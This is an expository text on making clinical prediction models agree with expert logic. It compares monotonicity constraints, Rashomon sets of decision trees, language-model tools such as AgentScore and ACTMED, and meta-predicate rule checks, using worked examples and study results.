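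In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tried such constraints on models that used the records of 85,432 Americans treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years after treatment. Five clinicians answered a survey about how an increase in each input would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. The researchers took the inputs on which most clinicians agreed, discussed them with their main clinical collaborator, and settled on nine constraints. Predicted survival must not rise with age, other illnesses, four measures of the cancer's stage, the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood, or two grades of how abnormal the cancer cells look.

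The researchers used XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. Trained on 68,345 patients without constraints, it sometimes predicted better survival as PSA or tumor stage rose. Adding constraints removed these reversals and left the area under the curve at 0.77. The researchers also trained both versions on random groups of 100 to 8,000 patients. The constraints improved predictions with 100 or 200 patients and made no clear difference with more. Reversing all nine constraints made predictions significantly worse at every size.

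The constraints don't reduce accuracy because many models fit the same records about equally well, so ruling out the unreasonable ones still leaves accurate ones. Pazzani and colleagues had found the same with short lists of rules for dementia.

A constraint can keep a model from learning an effect in the wrong direction, but it can't supply information missing from the records. In the hypothetical pneumonia example, a program forbidden to learn that asthma lowers risk can do no better than ignore asthma. It will then predict a risk of about 10% for an asthmatic patient, half the true risk of sending that patient home. The constraint also removes the strange rule that alerted the doctors.

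A developer can keep a model from using a test by deleting it from the data, but the model may use another test instead. Without test A, the hospital's program would build its tree on D, which measures the same substance, and accuracy would fall by only one point. Without A and D, the best tree would be correct for 80% of patients.

Requiring a test is harder, because a program that must include B in every path can add B below A and give the same verdict whatever B's result. As with BMI in the diabetes tree, the requirement must be that B's result changes some verdicts. Constraints can also be soft. Sirocchi and colleagues, for example, gave extra weight to errors on patients whom a guideline classifies correctly.

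Taking the cost of each test into account can correct a bad order, such as the cirrhosis tree that starts with a biopsy. The biopsy gains about 2.4 times as much information as the blood test. If the program divides each test's information gain by its cost, it will start with the blood test whenever the biopsy costs more than 2.4 times as much, as a physician would. But someone has to express the biopsy's risk and discomfort as numbers and include them in its cost along with the price.

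### Choice among near-equals

Instead of stating constraints in advance, experts can look at all the good models and choose one. The set of models that perform almost as well as the best is known as the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For decision trees with a penalized score $R(T)$, it is

$$\{\,T : R(T) \le R(T_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon\,\}$$

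where the user chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the best tree for the hospital uses only test A. A tolerance of 0.015 also admits these alternatives:

| The tree predicts "ill" if | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Leaves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is positive | 100 | 100 | 2 | 0.120 |
| A is positive, and so is B or C | 136 | 36 | 4 | 0.126 |
| A is positive, or B and C both are | 36 | 136 | 4 | 0.126 |
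| At least two tests are positive | 72 | 72 | 6 | 0.132 |

The two trees with four leaves are equally accurate but make opposite kinds of mistake. A physician might want the tree that misses 36 patients for malaria, and the one that gives 36 false alarms before chemotherapy. The set also contains trees that take the majority vote in a different order, so an expert could choose one that starts with the cheapest test.

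Programs can find this set without building every possible tree, because they can reject a whole family of trees as soon as its first few questions make a good score impossible. Suppose a tree starts with B and calls everyone who is negative "well". That misses 200 ill patients, or 0.100 of the total. Among the B-positives, some ill and well patients have identical results on A and C, so any tree will misclassify at least 72 of them, or 0.036. Adding 0.02 for two leaves gives a score of at least 0.156, which is above the limit of 0.135, so the program can discard every tree that begins this way.

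TreeFARMS, a program from 2022, lists the complete set for small trees. In 2025, Babbar and colleagues extended their lookahead method to the same task, using faster, greedy search lower in the tree to handle larger problems. The set can still contain thousands of trees. TimberTrek, a visual browser, groups them by their first test, then by their second, so a specialist can go straight to the trees that begin with a particular test.

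The method produces a set of small trees and keeps the loss of accuracy on the training data within a limit the user sets. It can satisfy both criteria because every tree in the set is small and an expert picks the one with the best logic. But the set may contain no tree that an expert would accept, particularly if the data is misleading.

Experts also need to see enough of each model to choose well. In a second experiment, Vallon and colleagues asked six clinicians to compare their constrained and unconstrained models, both trained on 400 patients. For each of 216 patients, one clinician saw a SHAP chart of each model's five most important inputs and picked the prediction they thought was better. The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

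The clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two models' SHAP scores differed more, and the researchers take this as first evidence that clinicians can tell such models apart. The evidence is weak because a chart for one patient can't show whether predicted survival would improve if the patient's PSA were higher, which is the kind of fault the constraints removed. The neurologists in Pazzani's study read whole lists of rules and did prefer the constrained ones. Experts who choose from a Rashomon set should likewise see the whole tree.

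### Rules from a language model, checked on data

Physicians often reason with quantities that a database doesn't list, such as the ratio of heart rate to blood pressure or a fall in lung function since last year. A tree can use such a quantity only if someone has first thought to calculate it. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a language model to propose such quantities. Its system, AgentScore, writes checklists of up to six yes-or-no rules. Each rule that a patient meets adds one point, and a patient whose total reaches a threshold counts as high-risk.

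A rule may compare a measurement with a threshold or a range, check for a category or a finding, or count how many of several findings are present. It may also use the ratio of two measurements, their difference or a change over time, and it may join simple rules with "and" or "or". AgentScore builds a checklist as follows:

1. A language model proposes rules. It sees descriptions of the variables and summary statistics, but no individual patient's record.
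2. A program tests each rule on patient data. It keeps a rule if its area under the curve is at least 0.60 and it doesn't pick out nearly the same ill patients as a rule already kept.
3. The language model reviews the surviving rules and rejects any that make no clinical sense.
4. The language model assembles a checklist and revises it over several rounds, while the program reports how well each version predicts.
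5. The program sets the threshold that best balances missed cases against false alarms.

The researchers compared AgentScore with other methods on eight tasks from American hospital records. The table shows the area under the curve for AgentScore, for decision trees up to four questions deep, and for FasterRisk, an established program for building point scores:

| Task | AgentScore | Decision tree | FasterRisk |
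|---|---|---|---|
| Death, atrial fibrillation | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Death, heart failure | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Long stay, chronic lung disease | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Long stay, lung cancer | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Long stay, pneumonia | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Long stay in intensive care | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Need for drugs to raise blood pressure | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
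| **Mean** | **0.71** | **0.73** | **0.68** |

Checklists score about two points lower than trees on average. Checking the rules on data matters more, since the mean fell to 0.59 when the researchers let the language model write checklists without any checks.

AgentScore guarantees a short checklist that anyone can add up, which serves interpretability. It also aims for logic, but with weaker guarantees. One of its checklists, for deaths from heart failure, gives a point for a creatinine level between 1.5 and 5.0. Creatinine rises as the kidneys fail, so a patient whose level rises from 4 to 6 loses a point despite getting worse. The same checklist gives a point for a white cell count between 10 and 20, so a patient whose count rises above 20 also loses a point. These ranges may fit a real pattern in the records, but a cardiologist would probably question them. The language model's review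 did not reject them, but a monotonicity constraint would have blocked both.

Clinicians nevertheless preferred AgentScore's checklists to FasterRisk's scores. The researchers asked 18 clinicians from six countries to compare four pairs of scores, one from each method, and to assume that both predicted equally well. The clinicians chose AgentScore in 85% of 72 judgments as the score that "better matches guideline-style clinical reasoning", in 71% as easier to use at the bedside, and in 81% as the one they would rather deploy.

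The 85% may partly reflect the format. The FasterRisk scores in the survey had weights such as +3 and +5, and clinicians commented that these would require mental arithmetic. Many guidelines are simple checklists, so a one-point list looks more like a guideline whatever it contains. But the clinicians also praised AgentScore's use of ratios that doctors already know, which concerns logic rather than format. A fairer test would present both sets of rules as one-point checklists.

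*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a short computer program instead of a checklist. The language model starts with a statistical summary of how each variable relates to the outcome in the training data. It also writes a table, from its general medical knowledge, that gives each variable's expected relationship to the outcome, the reason for it, and a suggested threshold. It then combines the summary and the table into a first program, with a comment giving the reason for each branch.

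It then revises the program in small steps. At each step it is given some of the patients whom the current version gets wrong, including some whom the previous version got right. The system saves every version that runs and at the end picks the one that does best on a separate group of patients. In one example, the first version correctly identified about 95% of the ill patients but only 15% of the well ones. The system chose the tenth version, which was more balanced.

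Xu and colleagues report that Medical Heuristic Learning does best when data are scarce. With only ten training patients, it had F1 scores of 0.623 for predicting depression and 0.685 on a critical care task, compared with 0.411 and 0.520 for CORELS, a program that finds the best short list of rules. F1 combines the share of ill patients found with the share of positive predictions that are right. Half the test patients were ill, so labelling every patient ill would score 0.667. The depression score is below that, and the critical care score is only slightly above it. With more data, several other methods overtook Medical Heuristic Learning.

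Anyone who can read code can follow the finished program, and its saved versions show how each rule came to be included. Its logic is less certain, because the automatic checks confirm that the code runs but not that the medical reasons in its comments are correct, and the study reports no ratings by clinicians.

### Choosing the next test

A checklist uses the same rules for everybody, but physicians choose the next test in light of the last result. ACTMED, which Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, describe, works in this way. For each test a patient hasn't had, a language model imagines several plausible results and estimates the probability of disease after each one. ACTMED then calculates how much the test would change the current probability $p$ on average:

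$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[p_j \log\frac{p_j}{p} + (1-p_j)\log\frac{1-p_j}{1-p}\right]$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability after imagined result $j$, and $M$ is the number of results. ACTMED recommends the test with the highest value, a clinician enters the real result, and the process starts again. If the probabilities are consistent with one another, this formula gives the same information gain that tree-building programs use. Like those programs, ACTMED looks only one test ahead, but it repeats the calculation for every patient.

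The researchers tested the method on kidney disease, hepatitis C and diabetes, with about 1,000 patients in all and at most three tests per patient. For hepatitis C and diabetes, the method was more accurate than a language model that chose three tests directly, and it also beat one that saw every test result. The model that chose directly picked almost the same tests for every diabetes patient.

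Three experienced clinicians and two senior medical students then reviewed 30 simulated cases with three decisions each. They judged ACTMED's choice of test and the resulting change in risk reasonable in 94.5% of 450 judgments. Several clinicians said its method resembled their own when no guideline applies. They also said practice differs when a protocol prescribes a particular test, such as PCR for COVID-19, and when doctors order some screening tests, such as broad cancer panels, that seldom find much.

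The 94.5% figure is encouraging, but the reviewers didn't rate any other method's choices for comparison. "Reasonable" is also a lower standard than "what I would have ordered".

ACTMED addresses the logic criterion mainly through the order in which it selects tests. It is only partly interpretable, because clinicians can see each imagined result and probability but not how the language model arrived at them. ACTMED can account for cost, though the experiments treated all tests as equally expensive. Its formula divides the gain by the logarithm of the cost, so the choice of test can depend on the currency unit. In the cirrhosis example, if a blood test costs \$10 and a biopsy \$1,000, the formula ranks the blood test first when prices are entered in dollars but the biopsy first when they are entered in cents.

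### Checking the kind of evidence

Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, check rules before anyone uses them. Their software, AnFiSA, helps geneticists find the few variants in a patient's DNA that might cause disease. Every variable in it has labels for its purpose, its field of knowledge, its biological scale and the method that produced it. The author of a rule declares which labels its evidence should have. These declarations are called meta-predicates, and the program accepts the rule only if

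$$\forall m \in M \;\; \exists v \in V : \; v \text{ has label } m$$

Each declared label in $M$ must fit at least one of the variables $V$ in the rule. In one example from the paper, a rule is labeled as using human genetics at the level of a single variant. The program rejects the rule because it actually uses pLI, which comes from population genetics and describes a whole gene.

AnFiSA applies its rules in a fixed sequence, and the first one that fits a variant decides the outcome. This helps satisfy the interpretability criterion because a geneticist can look up which rule accepted or rejected any variant, even in a protocol that reduces 5.6 million variants to 55. The labels help satisfy the logic criterion. Checking them doesn't change how an accepted rule predicts, so it doesn't reduce accuracy by itself.

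The same idea could catch missing evidence in other fields. If hospitals required a sepsis rule to use both a laboratory result and a vital sign, the rule that uses only lactate would fail. But a rule could pass by adding a condition that never matters, such as "or temperature above 50°C". It could also include evidence of a kind nobody declared, because the software can't yet forbid a label. The labels also don't specify in which direction a result should count.

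### What would happen to the one-test tree?

The methods would treat the hospital's one-test tree very differently:

| Method | Likely effect on the tree that uses only A |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity constraints | None, because a positive result already counts toward illness |
| Test costs | They make it harder for B and C to enter the tree |
| Rashomon set | The tree stays, but experts can see its rivals |
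| AgentScore | A checklist of A, B and C replaces it, with "ill" at two points |
| Medical Heuristic Learning | Hard to predict, though the errors it sees might lead it to add B and C |
| ACTMED | Depends on when it stops testing |
| Meta-predicates | The tree fails if the declared evidence includes a kind that only B or C provides |

ACTMED stops testing when the expected gain from the next test is less than the gain from moving the probability a set share of the way toward 50%. After a positive result on A, the probability of illness is 90%. If the share is one half, the target is 70% and the minimum gain is 0.222 bits. B's expected gain is only 0.105 bits, so ACTMED stops, which produces the one-test tree. If the share is 0.3, the target is 78% and the minimum is 0.089 bits. ACTMED then orders B, and orders C only if A and B give different results, which is equivalent to a majority vote.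 The right share depends on how doctors treat the disease.

### Building in experts' errors

Every method that makes a model agree with experts can also make it repeat their mistakes. Monotonicity constraints carry less risk than most, because experts only have to say whether a finding raises or lowers the prediction. But some findings don't work in a single direction. If a model is constrained so that a higher temperature can only make sepsis more likely, it can't learn that an unusually low temperature is also a warning sign.

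Testing may not expose a wrong constraint. The prostate cancer model got clearly worse when the researchers reversed all nine constraints, but doing the same with the dementia rules lowered their performance by only a few points. One mistaken constraint among nine could easily go unnoticed. The five clinicians in the prostate cancer survey worked with the same research team, so specialists elsewhere might have given different answers.

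A language model that screens out implausible rules may also reject rules that are true but unfamiliar. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues acknowledge that AgentScore can miss patterns that its language model would not propose. Developers can at least list the rules that passed the statistical test but failed the plausibility review, and ask specialists to check them.

Constraints allow a similar check, in which a developer trains the model with and without each one and looks for patients whose predictions change a lot. If the unconstrained model predicts that those patients will do better than experts expect, someone should find out whether the patients received different treatment, the records are wrong, or the experts are mistaken.
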